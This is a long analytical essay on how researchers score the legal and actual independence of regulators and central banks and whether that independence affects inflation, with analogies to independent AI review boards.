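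When they reanalysed Gilardi's 106 regulators with their revised scores, the advantage of telecommunications and electricity regulators fell only from 0.32 to 0.29. Gilardi had also found that legal independence rises with the likelihood that a rival party will replace the government, but declines where replacement is very frequent. That decline disappeared with the revised scores. The revised scores also correlated slightly better with another researcher's assessments of sixteen agencies' actual independence from politicians and industry (0.34 compared with 0.23), but neither correlation was statistically significant.

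A single score may be the wrong way to measure independence. *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin, 2013) recorded 50 features of 321 US federal agencies from the laws in force in 2013 and estimated two scores for each agency. One covers limits on appointing and removing its key officials, and the other limits on political review of its decisions.

The first score draws on rules such as those for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president must choose respected experts in nuclear safety who have no significant financial relationship with the Department of Energy, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. The second score covers rules that apply once officials are in office. For example, most agencies must submit their budgets and economically significant rules to the White House budget office, but some are exempt. Some agencies can also raise and spend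 money without a congressional appropriation.

The usual labels do not always match agencies' legal protections. Six bureaus inside ordinary government departments have members whom the president can remove only for cause. The Federal Communications Commission, which scholars usually count as independent, has no such clause in its statute. Selin found that protection from review affects how much influence the president and Congress have, so an index that covers only tenure would omit an important part of independence.

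Selin's first score covers much more than who makes the appointment, so her work does not necessarily contradict the case for dropping appointment rules. The score also includes fixed terms and protection from removal, which Hanretty and Koop kept in their model, and staggered terms, which they did not examine.

Both models require data on many agencies. There are only a handful of AI boards and trusts, so a researcher could not estimate the β values and would have to borrow them from other fields or choose weights by judgement.

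### Asking central bankers for the weights

The IMF index takes its weights from a survey. Adrian and colleagues wrote to 193 monetary authorities and received 87 responses, including 20 from governors and 37 from general counsels or heads of legal departments. Respondents rated ten items from 0 ("should not be considered") to 5 ("critical"). The authors also scored the laws of 151 authorities on the same items:

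| Item | Respondents who rated it critical | Authorities that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Governor independent of the executive | 62% | 25% |
| Governing body independent of the executive | 51% | 17% |
| No role for the legislature in the annual budget | 66% | 51% |
| Monetary policy free from executive approval or participation | 64% | 58% |
| Price stability as the primary objective | 56% | 52% |
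| Ban on long-term lending to the government | 55% | 50% |
| Ban on short-term lending to the government | 58% | 32% |
| Financial independence, such as separate capital and reserves | 74% | 43% |
| Limits on lending outside the financial system | 59% | 46% |
| State auditors barred from reviewing policy | 68% | 46% |

Weighting the items by their survey ratings probably changes the scores very little. The average ratings ranged from about 4.1 for the ban on short-term lending to about 4.7 for financial independence. If the weights are proportional to these averages, they range only from about 9.5 to 10.8 percent, and no authority's score could differ from an equally weighted one by more than about 0.02. Adrian and colleagues left a comparison with equal weights to a later paper.

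The respondents also have an interest in the answer. Central bankers may rate control over their bank's finances highly because it protects their independence, or because they like having it. Wealthy countries were also more likely to respond, with replies from 70 percent of high-income countries but only 17 percent of African ones. A survey asking AI evaluators what makes an evaluator independent would have similar problems.

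The way the IMF index scores each item matters much more than the weights. Every item is worth 1 or 0, and some require several conditions at once. A governor counts as independent only if the following are all true:

- the term is longer than the electoral cycle
- someone outside the executive takes part in the appointment
- the government can dismiss the governor only for cause and not over policy
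- the governor receives pay
- the governor cannot hold another high executive post

Adrian and colleagues adopted this rule because older indices give partial credit for protections that may be worthless on their own. In the 1992 scheme, a bank earns 0.15 of the 0.20 available points if its board appoints the governor for ten years and the governor may hold no other office, even if the government can dismiss the governor at any time without a reason. The stricter rule helps explain why scores are lower on average on the IMF index than on Romelli's.

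Romelli instead collected more items, 42 in all. He weights each dimension equally, and Adrian and colleagues object that this gives individual questions unequal weights. The question on whether the central bank approves its own annual budget counts for 1.4 percent of the total, while the question on its reporting duties counts for 8.3 percent. If Romelli had merged his dimensions for financial independence and reporting, the reporting question would also have counted for only about 1.4 percent. He calls equal weights a conservative choice and also tested his results with other weights.

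Researchers even disagree about whether some items raise or lower independence. Gilardi counts reporting duties to parliament against independence. Romelli counts regular reporting in favor of it, arguing that disclosure makes it harder for the executive to capture the bank. Adrian and colleagues left reporting out, noting that the US Congress imposed extensive reporting duties on the Federal Reserve in the late 1970s to reduce its independence. Requiring an AI board to report to legislators might expose secret pressure from a company, or it might give politicians an opportunity to apply pressure themselves.

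### When one clause cancels the rest

The AI safety board invented earlier, whose decisions the government may overrule whenever it likes, has values of 0.50 for term, 0.25 for appointment, 0.83 for dismissal and 0 for override. Its score depends heavily on how the coder combines them. The table below compares it with the same board under a milder override clause, which requires due process and lets the board protest (0.20), and with the rival board whose members a minister can dismiss at will but whose decisions nobody can reverse:

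| Way of combining the four values | Board | Board with milder override | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 0.395 | 0.445 | 0.31 |
| Override carries half the weight | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four values, so a single zero makes the score zero. Override has 25 percent of the weight in the simple mean. In the weighted sums, the original board and its rival switch places once override has more than about 31 percent. Weights made little difference between Mangano's two indices, but they can change a ranking when two bodies have opposite strengths.

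One clause cancels another if it gives the government a different way to get the result the other clause was meant to prevent. Dismissal at will cancels a long term of office, because the term no longer determines when the member leaves. Adrian and colleagues point out that strong protection from dismissal is likewise worth little in a job that lasts one year. If the board's purpose is to stop releases, an unconditional override cancels the protection of members' jobs, because the government can let a release go ahead without dismissing anyone. But that protection still matters if the board's purpose is to inform the public, because members with secure jobs are more likely to announce that the government overruled them.

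The invented board would fail the IMF's conditions for a governing body even without the override clause, because the cabinet alone appoints its members. Hanretty and Koop would leave this kind of rule out of the index, which would raise the board's simple mean to 0.44. The two methods thus disagree on whether an appointment rule is essential or irrelevant, and both have evidence or arguments behind them.

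There is still a good case for adding up the item scores. A zero is often only the bottom of a scale that someone chose, and doesn't prove that a body has no independence. West Germany's central bank law scored highest for the 1980s in the 1992 study, but it scored 0 on whether the governor could hold another office. Taking the lowest value or the geometric mean of the items would have given it 0 overall, the same as a bank with no protections. The jump from 0 to 0.38 in the table also seems far too large for a clause that only adds due process and a right to protest.

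Strict rules also magnify coding errors. Suppose that a governor meets all five of the IMF's conditions, and that a coder has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The coder will give the correct score only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵), and every mistake will turn a 1 into a 0. In a simple mean of five items, one mistake would lower the score by only 0.20. Adding up the items also registers gradual reform. If a government lengthened its AI board's terms from three years to eight but kept the power to overrule it, the members would be better able to speak out and the sum would rise, but the lowest value would stay at 0.

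A compromise is to require several conditions together only where they depend on each other, as term and dismissal do, and to keep the remaining scores separate. The invented board would then get 0.53 for the rules on its members and 0 for override, and its rival would get 0.08 and 1.00. Irion and Ledger do something similar by plotting five dimensions on a chart instead of computing a total. But they still add up the items within each dimension, and one dimension combines the questions on whether anyone can instruct a regulator or overturn its decisions with eight others, several of them about its powers. A regulator with wide powers could therefore score well on that dimension even if a minister could reverse all its decisions.

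## Does independence in law lead to independence in practice?

Legal protection probably makes regulators somewhat more independent in practice, but the general strength of a country's rule of law seems to matter more. The evidence is thin because researchers have to infer actual independence, mostly from what happens to the people in charge.

### What researchers can observe

Most tests rely on departures. Hanretty and Koop borrowed two measures from research on central banks. An agency's turnover rate is 1 divided by the average number of years its chief executives serve, so an agency whose heads last five years on average has a rate of 0.20. Its political vulnerability is the share of changes of government after which the chief executive also changes within six months. Hanretty and Koop expressed each measure in standard deviations from its average and combined them:

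actual independence = 1 − (turnover + vulnerability) / 2

The average agency scores 1. Sweden's environment agency, with a turnover rate of 0.07 and a vulnerability of 0, scores about 1.8, close to the top of the sample. The UK's Office of Fair Trading, with a turnover rate of 0.16 and a vulnerability of 0.25, scores about 0.55.

Governments rarely dismiss agency heads outright, since most leave before they are forced out. More often, a government declines to reappoint someone it dislikes. Portugal's government did this to Abel Mateus, the head of the competition authority, after he argued with ministers over antitrust measures against former state-owned utilities.

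Low turnover does not show that a regulator is independent, because a compliant one may also serve for decades. Hanretty and Koop concluded that subservience was unlikely among the 26 chief executives in their data who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen of them led agencies with a vulnerability of zero, but this is weak evidence, because someone who adapts to every new government would also survive every election. The biographies are more persuasive. For example, Valfrid Paulsson, the first head of the Swedish agency, successfully opposed his own government's plan to dam a river.

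High turnover is ambiguous too, since people also leave for better jobs or retire. Some legal protections also increase turnover. A ban on reappointment, for example, counts in favour of legal independence but forces the head out when the term ends. An agency with single five-year terms has a turnover rate of at least 0.20 a year. If another agency also has five-year terms but its obedient heads each win two renewals, its rate is only 0.07.

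The vulnerability measure counts many coincidental departures. The average turnover rate was 0.19 a year, so a departure would fall within roughly 9 percent of six-month periods even if politics had nothing to do with it. Average vulnerability was also 9 percent, so on average chief executives were about as likely to leave after a change of government as at any other time. Much of the variation between agencies could therefore be noise, although some governments clearly did replace regulators for political reasons. In 2004, for example, a new Greek government replaced the whole board of the financial markets regulator.

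Both measures also track only the head of an agency. The US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describes what happened at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He named a new chair on his first day, as the statute allows, and fired two other commissioners in March. The vulnerability measure would count the routine change of chair but not the firings.

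Party ties and contacts can fill some of these gaps. Gilardi and Maggetti list indicators such as partisan nominations, how often people move between the agency and politics, how often the agency and politicians are in contact, and politicians' influence on the agency's budget. They use a similar list for the regulated industry. Party ties help identify whom a government trusted at the time of appointment, but the appointee may outlast that government. Jens Kampmann, a former Social Democrat, ran Denmark's environmental regulator for years under Conservative-led governments. In a count of party ties, he would be classed as a partisan even though his ties were to the opposition, and a compliant official who belonged to no party would be left out. Frequent contact is just as hard to interpret, because a regulator may need information from the people it is supposed to resist.

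Expert questionnaires can cover influence on decisions that personnel records don't show. However, experts in different countries may apply different standards, and an expert who knows that a statute is strong may assume that practice follows it. That assumption would make law and practice appear correlated even if they were not. Hanretty and Koop avoided one organisation's ratings of the rule of law partly because they could not tell whether respondents in different countries had understood the questions the same way.

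A researcher can also collect recorded cases of political pressure. In August 2025 Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over unproven allegations of mortgage fraud. According to The Korea Herald's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*, no president had tried to oust a governor since the bank's founding in 1913. Trump's administration also opened a criminal investigation into the bank's then chair and later dropped it. Cook kept her post, so turnover data would not show the attempt to remove her. But public records miss threats that both sides keep quiet, and politicians don't need to threaten a regulator who already does what they want.

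### Two tests on European regulators

Hanretty and Koop ran the larger test, using press releases and newspaper archives to trace the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. They related each agency's actual independence to its legal independence, using a regression that allowed for differences between countries. Their preferred model also included a World Bank measure of the rule of law and the number of veto players (actors, such as coalition parties, whose agreement a government needs to act).

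Legal independence had a statistically significant effect. An increase of one standard deviation in the legal score went with an increase of about 0.23 points in actual independence, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The same increase in the rule of law went with an increase of about 0.49 points. Hanretty and Koop illustrate the difference with the Greek financial regulator. For it to be as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator the third-highest legal score in the sample.

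Separate models for the two proxies show the size of the effect. If a legislature raised an agency's legal score by 0.5, half the length of the scale, the model for vulnerability implies that the share of government changes followed by a new chief executive would fall by about 9 percentage points, which is as large as the average share. The model for turnover implies that an average tenure of 5.3 years would rise to about 7, but this result was significant only at the 10 percent level.

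These results depend on some of the researchers' choices. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government, legal independence was no longer significant even at the 10 percent level. Longer periods include more departures unrelated to politics, so the loss of significance could be due to noise, but it could also mean that the original result was partly luck. The two sides of the regression also overlap somewhat, because several items in the legal index concern how long the chief executive may serve, and longer terms reduce turnover almost automatically. Hanretty and Koop reply that the index has few such items and that many heads left before their terms ended.

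Maggetti's 2007 study reached a more sceptical conclusion. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each case a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in a set. A regulator might score 0.7 for legal independence and 0.4 for actual independence. Legal independence would be sufficient for actual independence only if no agency scored lower on the second measure than on the first, and necessary only if no agency scored higher.

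Legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice among the 16 regulators that Gilardi and Maggetti plot in their summary of this research. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications regulator had strong legal protection but little independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper. When Gilardi and Maggetti fitted a line through the 16 cases, an increase of 1 in legal independence went with an increase of 0.37 in actual independence (standard error 0.43).

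### Why the two tests disagree

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can make regulators more independent on average without being necessary or sufficient in every case. Gilardi and Maggetti's estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only sixteen agencies. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 1.29, so the data are compatible with legal independence moderately reducing independence in practice, having no effect on it, or increasing it one for one.

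Different proxies probably explain only part of the disagreement. Maggetti looked at contacts and budgets as well as departures, but for departures he measured how many chief executives left before completing two thirds of their term. Hanretty and Koop report a correlation of 0.67 between that measure and theirs, which is fairly high, although both would miss a compliant regulator who stayed in office.

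The choice of control variables matters more. In Hanretty and Koop's data, the simple correlation between legal and actual independence was only 0.03, and the effect appeared once they controlled for the rule of law and veto players. A plausible reason is that governments grant legal protection where regulators would otherwise have little. Gilardi found that countries with fewer veto players tend to give their regulators more legal independence, while Hanretty and Koop found that regulators in such countries have less independence in practice. The simple correlation could therefore hide a real effect of the law. Germany fits this account because its regulators have low legal scores on average, but its financial regulator is quite independent in practice.

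Strengthening an AI review body's statute might make that body more independent. But ranking bodies from many countries by their statutes could still be almost useless for finding which are most independent now, as it would have been for these 87 regulators. Raters would also need information about each country's courts and politics, and for a private body, perhaps about who can enforce its charter.

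Gilardi and Maggetti report that actual independence from politicians tended to be high in older agencies, and in agencies with both strong legal protection and several veto players around them. This suggests that legal protection works in combination with other factors. A government with many veto players may find it hard to repeal a protective statute or agree on retaliation against a regulator. The evidence on age is less consistent. Hanretty and Koop found no significant effect, though they compared agencies with one another and did not follow the same agencies as they grew older.

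### Which protections matter for courts

Research on courts has produced similar disagreements. In *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003), Feld and Voigt used questionnaires to build separate indicators of the legal and actual independence of countries' highest courts. The indicator of actual independence included how long judges served and whether any had lost office early. Only this indicator was associated with economic growth. But Hayo and Voigt later found that legal protection helped to explain judges' independence in practice, and Hanretty and Koop cite their study to support the same expectation for regulators.

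Melton and Ginsburg (2014) argue in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* that legal protections work together, so studies that add them up or test them one at a time can overlook the combinations that matter. Earlier studies might have missed an effect for this reason. In Melton and Ginsburg's results, only the rules on selecting and removing judges increased independence in practice, and they did so in combination.

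The finding makes sense because a government that can choose judges freely can wait for vacancies and appoint its allies, even if it cannot remove anyone. A government that must share the choice but can dismiss judges at will can keep firing them until the others become careful not to oppose it. The finding gives some reason to keep the appointment rules that Hanretty and Koop dropped from their index. Courts differ from regulators, however, and it is unclear whether the same two protections would matter most for an AI board.

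### When the law changes but the text does not

A legal score can also be wrong because the law has changed. Hanretty and Koop note that many regulators' statutes changed in the 1990s, and partly for this reason they repeated their analysis on a shorter period. Coders can find an amendment by reading the new text, but they may miss a court ruling that leaves the text unchanged, such as the US Supreme Court's decision on 29 June 2026 to remove a protection for American regulators.

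The statute allows the president to remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The US Supreme Court upheld this clause in 1935. When Trump fired the commissioners Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya in 2025, he gave none of these reasons and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held by six votes to three that the clause is unconstitutional, because the commission exercises executive power and the president must be able to remove those who exercise it for him. The Court also overruled the 1935 decision.

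In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court took a different view of the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". By five votes to four, the Court upheld this protection and let Cook stay in office while she challenges her removal. The majority relied on the history of the early national banks, which had also operated independently of the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

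The central bank scales of 1992, applied to individual members of each board, give these values:

| | Term | Dismissal | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, from the text, before and after the ruling | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| FTC, from the law as it now stands | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Federal Reserve, from the text, before and after the ruling | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Federal Reserve, from the law as it now stands | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

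The FTC's score for term length falls to 0 because the 1992 scale gives no credit for a term that lasts only as long as the appointer wishes. If a coder kept the score for a seven-year term, the FTC's mean would be 0.375. A coder who read only the statute would still rate both bodies as well protected and give them similar scores.

Knowing about the ruling would not entirely solve the problem, because the two items on dismissal make up less than 7 percent of Gilardi's index. If a coder lowered both from 0.67 to 0 and changed nothing else, the commission's score would fall by only about 0.04.

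The error would affect more than one agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), dozens of American agencies have similar removal clauses, and the president can probably now remove their members at will. Other protections may also have weakened. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the ruling in effect ends the requirement that the FTC be bipartisan. Selin's index of US agencies includes such rules, so it would also need recoding.

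The Court's reasoning creates a possible trade-off between power and independence. The Congressional Research Service lists issuing binding rules, adjudicating cases in-house and suing on behalf of the United States as exercises of executive power. If Congress gave an AI regulator these powers, it probably could not protect the regulator's members from dismissal. It might be able to protect the members of a board that only gave advice, since the Court did not rule on offices without executive power. Congress could also support independence in other ways, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts, but Gilardi's index has no item for either requirement.

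Past years are hard to code too. On the Court's reading of the Constitution, the FTC's clause was never valid, but courts treated it as valid for 90 years. A historical index should probably use the law as courts applied it at the time, because that was the law presidents and commissioners faced. The period after March 2025 is still hard to code under that rule, because Slaughter won in the lower courts but the Supreme Court blocked her reinstatement while the case continued. She had lost her job in practice more than a year before the Court struck down her protection.

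The Cook ruling does not change the Federal Reserve's score, but it gives coders better grounds for it. The government had argued that "cause" could include any concern the president had about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. If the Court had agreed, a value near 0.17 would have been more accurate than 0.83. The Congressional Research Service explains that the majority found this definition too lenient and Cook's too strict, but did not adopt another. The majority did say that the threshold must be substantial.

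The 1992 scale omits the protections that kept Cook in office. The Court held that judges may review a governor's removal, that she must receive notice and a hearing before being removed, and that a court may keep her in office during the lawsuit. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, as quoted by Ballotpedia, that lifting the order protecting Cook would make for-cause protection "little more than at-will employment". Anyone scoring an AI body's charter might therefore ask whether a dismissed member could go to court, and whether the member would keep the job in the meantime.

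Statutes protected both Slaughter and Cook from removal, and the same president tried to remove both within six months. Courts kept Cook in her job, while Slaughter lost hers. This fits the idea that a removal clause protects officials only as far as courts will enforce it. Two cases cannot establish that, especially since the Federal Reserve has a different history and more prestige than the FTC.

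Even the protection that Cook won may prove limited. In October 2026 Trump set up a committee to consider whether there is cause to remove her, and it has scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). One of its three members is Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, who had already said the president had cause to fire her, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Convenes a Handpicked Panel to Manufacture a Case Against Fed Governor*, an opinion piece hostile to the administration. If the courts accept this hearing and interpret "cause" broadly, a president could remove a governor over policy as long as he found another reason first, and the statute would still score 0.83.

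## Does legal independence improve outcomes?

Legal independence has probably helped central banks in some countries keep inflation low, but the evidence is weaker than the popularity of independent central banks suggests. In the most detailed of the early studies, legal limits on lending to the government accounted for the link between independence and low inflation in industrial countries, while the rules on appointing and dismissing governors added nothing measurable.

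Economists have tested the effect of central bank independence on inflation far more than on any other outcome. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) gives two reasons why a government might push its central bank towards inflation. The government may want the bank to create money to pay its bills, or to increase the money supply unexpectedly, which lowers unemployment until wages and prices catch up, leaving only the inflation. A bank that can refuse both requests should therefore deliver lower inflation.

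### Industrial and developing countries

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control seemed to have little effect on growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so independence looked like a way to lower inflation without slowing growth or raising unemployment. The comparison became a textbook example, and Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, for instance, reproduces the scatterplot, which uses average inflation from 1955 to 1988. But a scatterplot of sixteen countries can't show whether independence lowered inflation or whether countries that disliked inflation chose independent banks.

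Cukierman and colleagues had a larger sample, with separate observations for each of four decades. They also recorded how often each country replaced its governor, because practice can differ greatly from the law. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, for example, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

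To stop a few countries with runaway inflation from dominating the results, the authors converted the inflation rate π into

D = π / (1 + π)

which is the share of its value that money loses in a year. If prices double, D is 0.5. They then related D to the legal score and to the governor's turnover rate, allowing for differences between decades. The table gives the coefficients, with t-statistics in brackets. A t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

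| | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | −0.06 (−2.54) | 0.01 (0.11) |
| Governor's turnover rate | −0.08 (−1.81) | 0.28 (4.80) |
| Observations | 79 | 135 |

In industrial countries, the law made a moderate difference. The model's predicted inflation for the 1980s is about 4 percent for West Germany, which had the highest score for legal independence, and about 7.5 percent for Belgium, which had one of the lowest.

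In developing countries, the legal score did not help predict inflation. Argentina's score was above the median, yet its money lost about 74 percent of its value a year in the 1980s. The turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor. The model predicts inflation of about 20 percent for a country that replaced its governor every five years, and about 28 percent for one that did so every two and a half years.

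The result for industrial countries depends on which legal rules go into the score. Cukierman and colleagues made a separate index of the limits on lending to the government, and it predicted inflation about as well as the full index. The rules on the governor, policy conflicts and the bank's objectives did not contribute significantly. The Congressional Research Service likewise concluded that the limits on lending seem to account for the results, that insulation from politics has a negligible effect, and that the researchers tend to neglect this finding.

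Designers of an AI review body can't directly copy the limits on central bank lending, because the body doesn't lend. The nearest equivalent might be a flat ban on a particular act, such as releasing a model before outsiders have tested it. If the comparison holds, such a ban could improve safety more than giving reviewers long terms of office, but this is only a guess based on a distant field.

The finding also doesn't prove that protecting governors is useless. Different legal protections often occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. When Cukierman and colleagues entered all eight legal variables at once, none, including those on lending, was significant at the 5 percent level. A stricter governor variable that required both a long term and protection from dismissal, as Adrian and colleagues' index does, might also have performed better.

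### Adding other explanations

A country's inflation depends on much more than its central bank. In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, Campillo and Miron (1997) related average inflation from 1973 to 1994 to the 1992 legal index, first alone and then with eight other variables: inflation from 1948 to 1972, political instability, imports as a share of the economy, national income, income per person, the exchange rate system, government debt, and the quality of national statistics, a rough measure of how easily a government could collect ordinary taxes instead of printing money.

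The coefficients below show how many percentage points of inflation go with a rise in the legal score from 0 to 1:

| | Legal index alone | With the other variables |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | −7.37 (t = −2.24), 18 countries | −3.45 (t = −0.71), 18 countries |
| Other countries | 61.33 (t = 1.16), 44 countries | 80.11 (t = 2.47), 31 countries |
| All countries | 18.88 (t = 0.62), 62 countries | 20.63 (t = 1.32), 49 countries |

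In the high-income countries, a legal independence score 0.5 higher was associated with inflation 3.7 points lower when the index was the only variable. When the other variables were included, the difference shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer significant. Openness to trade, low debt and good statistics were all associated with lower inflation. Campillo and Miron called it "inescapable" that central bank independence is not a substantial cause of low inflation.

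The evidence shows that the simple comparison is fragile, but it seems too strong to conclude that independence has no effect. The result is very imprecise because ten numbers were estimated from 18 countries. The 95 percent confidence interval for the same 0.5 rise in independence runs from inflation about 7 points lower to about 4 points higher, which easily includes the original estimate of 3.7 points lower.

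Controlling for some of the added variables may also hide part of a real effect. West Germany's legal score was the same in all four decades, so the independence of its central bank may have lowered inflation before 1973 as well. Holding that earlier inflation constant would then remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Maurice Obstfeld, in a comment published with the paper, raised a similar possibility about debt. An independent bank that refuses to finance the government may discourage it from borrowing, so low debt could be one of the ways independence lowers inflation. He doubted that this had happened in industrial countries, but he had not tested it.

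Taken literally, the result for the other countries means that raising the legal score by 0.1 increases inflation by 8 points. Nobody has a good theory of why a protective law would do this. Some governments may instead have passed such laws because inflation was already out of control. A few extreme cases also strongly influenced the estimates. When Campillo and Miron left out countries with average inflation above 100 percent, the coefficient for the full sample fell by half.

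### Who defends the central bank

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argues that economists had overlooked the politics behind central bank independence. Lower inflation helps some people and hurts others, and he cites studies in which more jobs were lost in reducing inflation where the central bank was more independent. A government under pressure from the people it hurts can change or ignore the law that grants independence. Independence therefore lasts only if someone powerful defends it, and Posen thinks the financial sector is the most likely defender, because inflation hurts banks and they have regular access to officials.

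He measured this support indirectly, through four features of a country that should make banks more opposed to inflation or better able to act on their opposition:

- banks may offer all kinds of financial services, so they have similar interests
- the central bank does not supervise them, so they have no other quarrel with it
- few parties share the legislature, so a national lobby can deal with a few leaders
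- the country is a federation, which gives organised groups more ways to influence policy

Posen's samples covered 17 OECD countries from 1950 to 1989, and those countries plus 15 developing ones from 1960 to 1989. According to Campillo and Miron's summary, financial opposition to inflation predicted both independence and low inflation, and independence no longer predicted inflation once Posen took that opposition into account. But his measure was not significant when they added it to their own model, and they found that much of its strength came from the 1960s.

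Even if Posen's result had held up, it could be read in two ways. The banks' support might have lowered inflation by other means, and the law itself had no effect. Or the banks might have used the law to get what they wanted, in which case the law did matter but a crude legal index measured it badly. Posen leans towards the second reading, since he argues that neither political support nor a protective statute is enough alone. For an AI safety board, this would mean asking who would object if the company weakened its charter, and whether they could stop it.

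Japan shows how hard these questions are to settle. Its central bank had one of the lowest scores for legal independence in the 1980s, at 0.18, but inflation was only about 3 percent. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, a sceptical summary, claims that the bank was far more independent in practice than on paper. Cukierman and colleagues describe it as subservient to a finance ministry that happened to dislike inflation. These explanations contradict each other, but both fit the inflation figures. If researchers can explain every exception by pointing to informal independence or unusually careful politicians, the theory is very difficult to refute.

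Exchange rate policy explains other exceptions. Belgium, Austria and the Netherlands tied their currencies to a stable foreign one, which restricted their monetary policy whatever their central bank laws allowed. The Congressional Research Service criticises the early studies for mixing periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, since central banks behave differently under the two systems.

### Following countries through a reform

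Following the same countries before and after they reform their central banks is better than comparing different countries, which differ in many other ways. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) predicted in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* that such reforms would work best where politicians face moderate constraints on their power. Politicians already under strong constraints are less likely to have adopted harmful policies, so there is less to fix, while those under weak constraints can ignore the new law. As predicted, reforms reduced inflation in the middle group and had little or no effect in the other two.

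This seems to conflict with the 1992 finding that the law mattered in industrial countries, where constraints on politicians are usually strong, but Cukierman and colleagues mostly compared countries whose laws had stayed the same for decades, while Acemoglu and colleagues studied what happened when laws changed. A long-standing law and the political constraints around it may have developed together, in which case the law's apparent effect in a comparison between countries would include the effect of those constraints.

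Acemoglu and colleagues also found signs of what they call a seesaw effect, in which government spending tended to rise in countries where reform lowered inflation. Politicians still wanted to reward their supporters, so when they lost one way of doing it they used another. An AI developer could do something similar. If its safety committee could block any model above a certain risk level, managers might classify fewer models as above it. The committee's record would then look good even though the company's releases might be no safer.

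Many countries adopted independent central banks after the 1980s. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* counts no central bank with strong legal independence in that decade and 28 in 2003, 13 of them in advanced economies and 15 in emerging and developing ones. The number with weak legal independence in emerging and developing economies fell from 32 to 6. The article concludes that independence was much more important for the fall in inflation in these economies than in advanced ones. This is the opposite of the split found in 1992 but is compatible with the idea that reform helps most where politicians face intermediate constraints.

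But inflation was falling almost everywhere, so a before-and-after comparison exaggerates what reform achieved. New Zealand restructured its central bank in 1990. According to figures from the Congressional Research Service, its inflation averaged 12.5 percent in the 1980s and 2.0 percent in the 1990s, a fall of 10.5 points. Inflation also fell in the other industrial countries covered, including Germany and Switzerland, whose banks already had the highest scores for legal independence. The average fall across all 18 countries was 4.9 points.

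New Zealand's inflation also started higher than most countries'. In the other four countries with double-digit inflation in the 1980s (Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain), inflation fell by an average of 8.8 points. New Zealand's fell by only 1.7 points more. The comparison is imperfect because those four governments also gave their central banks more independence during the 1990s, but it shows how much smaller a reform's apparent effect can be when there is a comparison group.

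Researchers have since paid more attention to developing countries and to other features of inflation. For example, Garriga and Rodriguez (2023) study how legal independence affects inflation volatility in developing countries. They study volatility because sudden swings can hurt investors, who may fear rising prices one month and falling prices the next.

### Problems with cause and measurement

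Inflation can also affect independence. Cukierman and colleagues tested both directions by relating each decade's inflation and turnover to those of the decade before. When turnover was higher by 0.1 a year, D was about 0.02 higher in the next decade, and when D was higher by 0.1, turnover was later about 0.05 higher. They describe a vicious circle in which high inflation discredits the central bank, the government gains more control over it, and inflation rises further.

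They also tried to isolate the effect of turnover by predicting it from earlier data, including the previous decade's inflation, and using only the predicted part. Predicted turnover was still linked to inflation. This method works only if past inflation affects present inflation solely through turnover or other variables in the model. That is doubtful, because in their own equations past inflation strongly predicted present inflation even when they held past turnover constant.

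Legal scores are less exposed to this problem because governments rarely change central bank laws, but they aren't immune to it. Daunfeldt and de Luna studied 23 OECD countries and found that price stability came before greater independence (cited in Pearlman and Sarantis, 2009, *Central Bank Independence*). If a country grants its central bank independence after it has brought inflation under control, later data will show an independent bank and stable prices, even though the law did not produce the stable prices.

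Another danger is that researchers choose their measure after seeing the results. Pearlman and Sarantis give an unusually candid example. The 1991 index by Grilli and colleagues deducts a point if a government representative sits on the central bank's board, with or without a vote. The Bundesbank would have lost the point because German law allowed a non-voting representative. Pearlman and Sarantis thought this surprising for a bank with such a good record on inflation, so they gave the point to any bank whose government representative could not vote. The new rule is sensible, and they applied it to other countries too. But they then compared the independence scores with inflation, when the Bundesbank's low inflation had already helped to raise its score.

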